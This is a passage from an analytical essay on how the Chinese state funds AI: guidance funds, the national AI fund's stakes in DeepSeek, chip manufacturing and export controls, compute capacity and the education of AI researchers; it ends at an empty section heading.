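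Tighter local budgets reduced subsidies after about 2021 or 2022, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Beijing has turned instead to investment funds, directed credit, tax incentives and orders to companies and institutions. This moves part of the cost off the public budget. If officials press a state-owned telecoms company to buy Chinese AI products it doesn't need, the company bears the cost, which won't appear in any science budget.

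### Guidance funds

A government guidance fund is a venture capital fund with a government as its founding investor. A ministry, province or city invests first and names the sectors it favours. It then recruits other investors, such as state-owned companies, banks and private firms, and usually leaves a professional manager to pick the companies. The fund buys shares in these companies and aims to sell them at a profit. If it succeeds, the government can invest the money again, which it can't do with a subsidy.

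Over two decades these funds have gathered 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments, according to *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* by Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who spent several weeks in China interviewing AI companies' investors and employees. The figure is the registered capital of 2,178 funds at the end of 2024, which is the amount investors promised rather than the amount they paid in. Excluding public-private partnerships for infrastructure, it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan. Between 2000 and 2023 nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to companies related to AI, a broad category that includes more than the developers of general-purpose models.

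State money often reaches companies through several layers of funds. In 2025 the main economic planning agency and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan. It invests in three regional funds, of about 30 to 47 billion yuan each, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, typically run by private venture capitalists, which buy shares in companies. The planners hope these funds will attract a trillion yuan from other investors.

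Guidance funds nominally have 15 to 20 years to produce a return, but Wang argues that the people who make the decisions rarely have that long. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review. They commonly require companies to put some of the money back into the local economy, so a company may open an office or a factory in a city where it has no other reason to be.

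Private fund managers have their own reasons to hurry. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on the stock market. For example, if a fund pays 100 million yuan for shares at 8% annual compound interest and the company has not listed after five years, the fund can demand about 147 million yuan. In roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable too. Funds have pursued founders' own assets and had founders who could not pay put on a national blacklist of debtors. Under guidance from China's top court, investors have only six months to use the right once a company misses its target, so each has a reason to claim before the others do.

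A founder who may owe 147 million yuan in five years will sensibly look for a product that sells, and is unlikely to spend those years on a new theory of intelligence. The leaders in Beijing may be quite willing to wait, but they don't sign the contracts. This is a serious problem for Goertzel's argument, which depends on public money reaching people who do long and uncertain research.

The funds also crowd into the same fields. When Beijing names a priority, provinces rewrite the mandates of their funds, and private investors and founders follow. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, called the competition among them "a significant waste of resources". Humanoid robots came next. The industry ministry issued guidelines for them in November 2023, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. Wang also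 mentions roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered over two years. The industry ministry counted only about 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, so the two counts must use very different definitions, and most of the 80,000 were probably never serious AI developers.

Wang doesn't regard all this as failure, because the industries advanced even though investors lost money. Around 500 Chinese electric-car ventures emerged between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 later closed. The survivors learned to make cars cheaply enough to beat foreign rivals, and BYD overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. In AI, competition among the many model developers cut the price of using a model by more than 90%.

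The comparison with carmakers works better for cheap, widely used AI than for AGI. A hundred carmakers can each learn to build a battery pack for a little less. But training a frontier model takes many scarce chips in one place, so 130 teams with a few chips each may all produce similar models, with none in the lead.

### Why the state's share has grown

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Wency Chen cites these figures from Zerone, a Chinese data company, in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026).

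State investors' share of AI funding rose partly because they invested more and partly because other investors pulled back. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened and Washington prepared restrictions on American investment. State money was also partly replacing investment that Beijing's own policies had helped drive away. Its 2018 rules on asset management cut off the largest source of private Chinese funding, and its 2021 crackdown on technology companies frightened investors. By 2024 venture capital funds were raising less than at almost any time in a decade.

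The 90% figure comes from Zerone's data on private equity across all industries, so it doesn't mean that the state pays for 90% of Chinese AI. The data exclude what Tencent or Alibaba spends on its own models out of profits, and what a rich founder puts into a company.

### The national AI fund

In January 2025, Beijing created the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). According to Wang, it was meant to back young companies across the supply chain, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that the fund's capital came from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund.

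By October 2026 the fund had disclosed three direct investments, according to 财新网. It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek. It joined a funding round that valued Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, at $35 billion. It also paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, implying a total value for Kling of about 123 billion yuan.

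In July 2026 Xi had urged financial firms to "invest early, invest small, invest for the long term". These deals seem neither early nor small. All three companies were already among the leaders in their field, and many private investors wanted shares in them. The DeepSeek and Kling stakes together used about 4% of the fund's capital. An industry ministry official said the fund had backed a number of high-quality projects, so it may have made smaller and earlier investments that it has not disclosed. Based on the known deals, though, the fund looks more like a late investor in successful companies than a funder of risky research.

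### What a stake of 0.28% can buy

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had built to trade shares using computer models. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders when its R1 model caused American technology stocks to fall in January 2025, the same month Beijing set up its AI fund. State investment therefore can't explain how DeepSeek became a leader in Chinese AI, although it may well affect what the company does next.

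DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June 2026. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports earlier speculation that the state's semiconductor fund would lead the round. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led it instead, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money. He told investors that DeepSeek wanted only to make its models more intelligent. A second, larger round followed in October.

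| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | about 350 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| From the national AI fund | 0.98 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
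| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

Reports put the first valuation at anywhere from about 330 billion to 400 billion yuan. The middle figure of 350 billion fits the company register best. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) gives the national fund's registered stake as about 0.28%, and 980 million is 0.28% of 350 billion.

The national fund appears in the register as a direct shareholder, unlike the other outside investors. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) explains that those investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and that they have no votes. The general partner makes the decisions in a limited partnership, and here it is a company in which Liang holds 99%, so he controls the shares that Tencent and CATL paid for.

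Even with full voting rights, the fund's 0.28% stake is too small to win a vote, block a sale or choose a director. Its money also gave it little leverage, since Liang put in about twenty times as much. The fund gained a small share of any profit, a formal relationship with the company and, as a direct shareholder under Chinese company law, the right to ask to see the accounts. That right may be useful, because DeepSeek gave prospective investors in its second round limited information.

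A contract can give a small shareholder much more power than its stake alone would. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Chinese officials have used such "golden shares" mainly to supervise companies that control news and video. The reported terms of the DeepSeek deal include no special rights of this kind, but companies don't always publish these agreements.

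Zhang thinks the purpose is coordination, and that Beijing wants DeepSeek to design its models for Chinese chips, which would create demand for the chips and encourage other developers to use them. That motive is plausible, but her account is weaker evidence of what the stake achieves, because she also reports that DeepSeek had adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips before the fund had invested anything.

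The second round brought in far more public money. State investors provided 27% of the total, or about 28 billion yuan, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which Zhidongxi (2026) relayed in Chinese in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each investor's share of the new partnership. Those shares and Tencent's reported investment of 10 billion yuan imply that China Mobile and the brokerage Citic Securities each put in about 8 billion yuan, a vehicle linked to the insurer China Life about 5 billion, and China Telecom about 3 billion.

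The same arithmetic suggests that the national fund again invested directly in DeepSeek rather than through the partnership. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653% of the partnership, so the partnership took in about 104.5 billion, while the whole round raised 105.5 billion. The difference of 1 billion matches what the fund reportedly invested, and the fund is not among the 31 new partners. If it did invest directly, it now owns about 0.39% of DeepSeek, after allowing for the dilution of its first stake.

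State-owned investors had almost no bargaining power with DeepSeek, even though the private company wanted 100 billion yuan. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted its investors and turned some away, and that those who asked for better terms were generally told there was no room for negotiation. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through the partnership. The rest accepted shares without votes, at a valuation about 75% higher than in June.

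Not all of the 28 billion yuan should be counted as AI policy. China Mobile sells cloud computing and could use DeepSeek's models in its own services, and Citic Securities is reportedly preparing the company's stock market listing. Both have ordinary business reasons to invest, though Beijing may have encouraged them as well. The second round makes DeepSeek less independent of the state, since future Chinese investors on this scale will often be state-owned. It also gives a company that says it is pursuing AGI the money to continue, with its founder still in charge. Goertzel might have hoped for something like this when he wrote of massive resources flowing to the field, although in this case the state was the last to invest.

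### Comparing Chinese and American money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The entire capital of China's national AI fund is about 3% of that amount. DeepSeek's two funding rounds, which broke records for a Chinese AI company, total about $23 billion, or 8% of the American figure.

The widely quoted $1.1 trillion total for the guidance funds covers two decades of promises to every favoured industry, so it is not comparable to one year of American investment. Spread evenly over 20 years, with a quarter for AI, it would be about $14 billion a year. This average is crude because the funds grew a great deal over the period and investors have not paid in everything they promised.

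The American figure is also incomplete, because it counts investment in companies and leaves out what Microsoft, Google and other giants spend on their own data centres and researchers. The same method would have missed DeepSeek before 2026, because a hedge fund financed it and there were no deals to count. In China, it is also hard to classify investment as private or state when a private manager invests a city's money. Price differences further complicate the comparison, since a yuan buys more of an engineer's work in Hangzhou than its dollar equivalent does in San Francisco, but no more chips on the world market.

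State funding seems unlikely to close the gap with American private investment. Bank of America forecast that the Chinese government would spend $56 billion on AI and data centres in 2025, only about a fifth of what private investors put into American AI companies that year. Any advantage China gains from the state's ability to concentrate resources doesn't come from the amount of money.

### Does the money work?

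It could lie in how well the state chooses. Economists have tested this, with results that point in different directions.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares where Chinese government funds and private venture capital funds invested, how promising the companies looked beforehand and how they did afterwards. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country. They backed companies with weaker signs of promise, but those companies then improved faster than the ones private funds had chosen. Private investors also tended to invest in companies after the government had, especially when a company looked weak and its home-town government had invested in it directly.

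This is the best evidence that state money can do some good in AI. A local government may know of a company that investors in Beijing or Shanghai have never heard of, and by investing it signals to them that the company is worth considering. But there are other possible explanations. Companies that start from a low base often improve faster regardless of who invests in them. A city that owns shares in a company may also give it contracts, which would help it grow even if its technology were no better. And private investors may follow the state because they expect it to protect the companies it backs.

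*Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, found much less benefit from subsidies. It used the 2007 to 2018 annual reports of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen to sort subsidies by stated purpose and compare them with each company's productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive companies tended to receive more. Their productivity then grew more slowly, if anything, and subsidies labelled for research and innovation did no better than the others. Subsidies were associated with higher employment in the same year, which may have been what local officials wanted.

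The two studies cover different kinds of funding and different companies, so their results are fairly easy to reconcile. A fund manager who owns shares gains if the company succeeds, while an official who hands out a subsidy may mostly want to avoid layoffs before the next review. Branstetter and his co-authors studied listed companies in all industries, few of which resemble a young AI developer. Their data also end before large language models became important, and productivity is an odd measure for a laboratory that may sell nothing for years. I expect their result to hold for routine local subsidies to AI companies, but it can't be used to judge whether a large, long-term investment in general intelligence would pay off.

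DiPippo and his RAND co-authors studied institutions and did not run a statistical test. They sort Chinese technology policy into five channels and 18 instruments and trace how each one works. They credit the system with impressive gains in technology and manufacturing, but find that corruption, short-termism and geographic restrictions have exposed serious weaknesses in local guidance funds. They add that political control of investment brings companies closer to the state's priorities but may lead to worse economic decisions.

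Corruption wastes money, but it also makes honest managers timid. If investigators may treat a failed investment as a sign of theft, the safest choice is a company that everyone already admires. In January 2025, the State Council tried to address some of this. It told local governments not to set up funds just to lure companies, encouraged them to relax their reinvestment demands, and asked them to tolerate some losses. Wang's account suggests that the old habits have survived so far. Fund managers probably won't trust the new tolerance until they see a colleague keep their job after losing a large sum on an honest investment.

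## Chips, computing power and electricity

DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026, but it can't freely buy the best chips. American export controls stop Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its newest products to China, and Chinese factories can't yet make chips as good. The Chinese state has tried for more than a decade to close this gap with investment, orders to buy Chinese chips and cheap electricity. China now has plenty of electricity and a large industry making ordinary chips, but AI processors are still scarce.

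### What developers use compute for

Training a large model means adjusting billions of connection strengths as it works through a huge body of text. Developers measure this work in arithmetic operations. Most of the Claude models that the American company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to a post by its co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. About 30,000 H100s could therefore do 10^26 operations in a little over three months. A large Chinese company could plausibly assemble that many chips of similar quality.

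Training runs are only part of the demand for compute. Researchers test new ideas on smaller models first, and most of the ideas fail. Answering users also takes compute, and a software agent that works for hours uses far more than a chatbot's reply. The American research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI scaling* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The group also finds that demand for model output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

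A developer with too few chips can still train one good model by giving it all of them, but its researchers will have to wait and its users will get slow or rationed service. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. China would therefore have to more than triple the computing capacity of its largest site every year to stay in the same relative position.

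### Which steps of chipmaking hold China back

Chinese companies are fairly good at chip design. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs the Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Software is a bigger weakness, because developers have written most AI code for Nvidia's programming system and adapting that code takes time. Huawei aims for Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

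Fabrication is harder. A factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, and finer circuits do more computing for the same area and power. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules. Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, whose best process is several years behind TSMC's.

SMIC is behind largely because of lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. SMIC uses older machines, which need several passes to print the finest layers. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which reduces the number of working chips on each wafer. By 2025 Chinese engineers had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet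 light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

Memory is another bottleneck. AI processors need a constant flow of data, so they sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. CXMT, China's biggest maker of standard computer memory, is developing its own high-bandwidth memory. It had about 4% of world sales of standard memory in the second quarter of 2025, according to its stock market prospectus. If CXMT can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, Huawei won't be able to finish some of the processors that SMIC has made for it.

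SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Chinese customers provided 90.8% of the revenue. SMIC's co-chief executive credited the growth to AI-related products, specifically power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These are supporting parts of an AI server, and SMIC can make them on older equipment. The results are therefore good evidence that Chinese buyers are switching to Chinese chips, but little help in estimating how many advanced processors SMIC can produce.

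Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that the training version of Huawei's Ascend 960 chip is due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, and that each 960 should be about twice as fast as its predecessor. The table compares manufacturers' figures, with those for Huawei's chips taken from its 2025 plans.

| Chip | Year | Peak speed (10^15 operations a second, 8-bit numbers) | Memory (gigabytes) |
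|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 2024 | 0.3 | 96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2.0 | 141 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | 4.5 | 192 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1.0 | 128 to 144 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 2027 (planned) | 2.0 | 288 |

If the plan holds, Huawei's best chip in 2027 will be about as fast as an Nvidia chip from 2024. Huawei compensates by connecting more of its chips, and it has announced a design meant to link a million processors. That approach needs many chips, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted it can't meet demand.

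Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei also called figures for Nvidia's Chinese market share hard to collect. Xu's claim is plausible, but sales are a poor measure of quality here because both governments have restricted what Nvidia can sell in China.

### The Big Fund and orders to buy Chinese

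The state's main tool for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies have invested in it in three phases, with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first phase went mostly to factories. The second put more into equipment and materials, where China depended most on foreign suppliers. The third has a 15-year life, which suits slow work such as lithography. The three phases total about 687 billion yuan, more than 11 times the national AI fund.

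Other state investors have followed. Feng (2026) reports in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* that China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan chip fund in July 2026. The insurer described the fund as "patient capital", a phrase that Party media were promoting that week. According to DiPippo and colleagues, Beijing prefers state-owned companies in expensive industries that supply the rest of the economy, and leaves faster-moving fields such as AI models to private firms.

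It is unclear whether more money would help. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed up the research. This is probably slightly overstated, because state investors can pay for production lines that lose money, and engineers learn by running them. But money alone can't replace years of trial and error, and 12 years of the Big Fund have not produced a commercial Chinese machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

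The state can also guarantee customers. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering some of the chips Nvidia designed for China, and the government told data centres built with state money to use Chinese processors. In the same forum, Paul Triolo points to government plans to buy computing services and to coordinate models, chips, cloud services and applications.

These orders help Huawei but hurt AI developers. A developer that switches from Nvidia to Ascend gets slower chips and less mature software, and its engineers spend months adapting code instead of improving the model. China's leaders may think the switch is worthwhile, since an industry that depends on Nvidia could lose its supply whenever the US government changes its policy. But the state's commitment to self-reliance can slow China's progress in AI, at least for a few years. Goertzel's argument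 didn't account for two national goals competing for the same engineers.

### Electricity

China's position in electricity is much better. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, also writing for DigiChina, counts about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity added in five years, including 315 gigawatts in 2025. Because of night and cloud, Chinese panels average around 14% of their maximum output, so the 2025 additions supply about 44 gigawatts on average. That is about as much as 44 of the largest AI data centres would use, at roughly one gigawatt each, though the grid would have to store some of the energy or burn coal at night.

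The state also subsidises electricity. In late 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut power bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips, which brought the price down to around 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 9 cents for American industry. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so paying the Chinese price instead of the American one would save about $400 a year on a chip that costs roughly $30,000.

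That is a small saving, and cheap power won't make up for a shortage of chips. Plentiful power is more useful, because American developers can wait years for a grid connection, while a Chinese developer with enough chips could connect them sooner. It also makes Huawei's inefficient hardware more practical to use. By outside estimates, the 384-chip Ascend system Huawei sold in 2025 did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip system but used nearly four times the electricity.

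### Idle data centres and scattered chips

China also wastes some of the compute it has, partly because local governments have raced to build data centres. Chinese business media estimated in early 2025 that up to 80% of newly built capacity was idle, though that figure is probably extreme.

The government's remedy is to pool the chips. In 2022 it named eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power, and began sending data from the crowded east to the western hubs for processing. It is now building a National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to find data centres with spare capacity and route work to them.

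Pooling chips across data centres works well for serving users and for small jobs, because each request can run on its own. It is poorly suited to training a frontier model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and delays between distant cities would leave most of them waiting. Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips in one run makes training harder still. A hundred idle centres with 1,000 chips each are therefore much less useful to a developer like DeepSeek than one centre with 100,000.

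Scattered purchasing makes the shortage worse. Schaefer cites figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, that put China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, compared with about 60% in the United States. State-owned companies and government agencies have usually preferred to buy their own servers. If ten agencies each needed 100 chips at their busiest but only 30 on average, they would buy 1,000 chips between them. A cloud company could perhaps serve all ten with 400 if their busy hours differed, leaving 600 for other users.

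The 28% figure covers all kinds of computing, so nobody can convert it directly into a number of wasted AI chips. China's big technology companies run large clouds of their own, so the waste probably affects them less than it affects agencies, universities and smaller firms. The state can do something about the waste, and Schaefer thinks this is why planners now emphasize efficiency so much.

### American rules on Nvidia sales

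The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China based on their performance in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and sold it legally in China until the US banned those sales in October 2023. Nvidia then made the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the US required a licence to export it, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock. That summer the US allowed sales again in exchange for a share of the revenue.

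In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further and agreed to consider licences for the H200 case by case. This was a large concession, because an H200 is nearly seven times as fast as an H20. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first, sales to China can't exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the US government collects 25% of the chips' value. The department kept its ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. Chinese officials were slow to accept the concession, because every H200 a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for Huawei.

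The US government has also begun to control AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew the models everywhere (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

### Smuggling and renting

Nvidia long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first public admission.

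Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was sending chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and told the senators that Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

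Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, but its scale is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. If all 140,000 were H100s in one building, they could do 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But smugglers sell in small lots to many buyers, who get no support from Nvidia and would struggle to combine the chips into one large cluster.

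Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Much of this renting has been legal because American rules mainly cover shipments of hardware. Renting may also be more useful than smuggling, since the chips can sit together in a properly run data centre. But a Chinese developer that depends on rented chips can lose access overnight if the host country or Washington changes the rules.

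### Does China have more compute than the United States?

CAICT has claimed that China holds 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31%. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) repeats the figures as evidence that China leads in total capacity. If the figures were right, China's shortage of computing power would be mostly due to how its capacity is organised.

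Outside estimates suggest the opposite. In 2025 Epoch AI compiled data on about 500 large AI clusters worldwide and found that the United States had 75% of their total performance and China had 15%. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the two countries together control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems. CAICT's shares for the two countries add up to only 70%, so CAICT must be measuring something broader.

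CAICT estimates each country's capacity from the AI servers shipped there over roughly six years, converted to a common measure of arithmetic speed. This includes old and weak chips, servers in small offices, and idle machines. Epoch AI counts large clusters of the kind that can train a frontier model. Its data cover only a fraction of the world's total, and it may well miss Chinese clusters because Chinese companies have become more secretive about their chips since the controls began. China's true share of large clusters could therefore be higher than 15%.

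CAICT's figure of 31% for the United States is hard to believe. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, that would leave only 1 to 11% for Google, Meta and everyone else in the country. The figures may be for different years, and the three companies rent some of their capacity abroad, but Google alone owns one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world. CAICT has probably undercounted American capacity or given too much weight to older Chinese servers.

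Qian and Liu also cite data centre counts of 5,381 for the United States and about 449 for China, which reverse the ranking of the two countries. These counts are no better as a measure of AI, because a data centre can be a single room of email servers or a campus that uses a gigawatt.

### Is the shortage decisive?

The strongest reason to think that access to chips isn't decisive comes from Anthropic, which has plenty of them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that McCandlish made a similar point the same day, saying that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same amount of compute or less.

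Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A developer with a sixth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's current model in about a year, and one with a tenth could do so in about 15 months, although the leader will have advanced by then. This assumes that the follower learns of better methods as soon as everyone else does, which is roughly true of published research but not of trade secrets.

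Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

By this formula, a laboratory with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the rival's speed. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as many researchers. China has a lot of engineers, but probably not that many more who can do frontier research. AI agents now do some of the work, but running them also takes chips. The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are a rough illustration of how much compute might matter.

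*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so when compute grows more slowly, algorithms also improve more slowly. The model rules out a Singularity driven by software alone, so if it is correct, a country short of chips can't reach one through better programming, however committed its government is.

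A shortage of compute seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from matching what American companies have already done. It is a much bigger obstacle to overtaking them, because finding a method that nobody has published takes many experiments, most of which fail.

### What export controls have done so far

There is good evidence that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s, using roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards topics such as compressing models and running them more cheaply.

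They also counted how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it, before and after major American policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 copies a week for each project linked to China, compared with 0.012 for each one linked to the United States. The increase was sharpest around controls on chips. But the absolute numbers are tiny, and interest in language models was growing quickly in China anyway. Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association, which can't establish that the controls caused the change.

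The controls also seem to have slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. Huawei can't fill its orders. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally during the year before Washington closed the gap in its rules. V3's success is sometimes cited as proof that the controls failed, but it is better evidence that their first version was badly designed.

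Efficiency doesn't cancel out China's chip shortage. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so an American company can use them on several times as many chips. A Chinese developer gains a lasting advantage from efficiency only if it keeps its methods secret, or if customers care more about price than about having the most capable model.

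## Researchers and scientific output

China is short of AI chips but has plenty of capable AI researchers. Its universities now educate more than half of the researchers who publish at the field's leading conference, and most of them stay to work in China. Goertzel argued in 2009 that a Chinese lead in AGI would depend on recruiting foreign experts. Few came, and Chinese companies built competitive models without them.

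### From school to doctorate

The state has the most control over researchers during their education, because it runs the schools and nearly all the leading universities. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* describes the national AI curriculum that the education ministry launched in spring 2025. Primary pupils learn simple programming logic, and senior high school students learn the basics of machine learning. More than 500 universities offer AI degree tracks. Many of the new degrees apply AI to fields such as medicine, law and farming, which suits the AI+ Initiative better than a search for AGI. Few of the school pupils will reach research posts before the 2030s.

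Today's researchers come from an earlier expansion of science and engineering education. Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in these subjects in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). China has about four times as many people, so it produces slightly fewer of these graduates per head. Its research workforce across all fields grew by half between 2020 and 2025, from 5.24 to 7.95 million full-time equivalents, according to official figures in Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026).

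China's best graduates used to go abroad for their doctorates, mostly to America. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019 (Simon, 2026, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*). By then the American government had begun restricting student visas, and the pandemic soon closed the border. Admission to American universities has also become less certain for Chinese students. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. The Economist reports this case and finds that about three-fifths of leading AI researchers with a Chinese first degree now continue their studies in China.

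### Where leading researchers work

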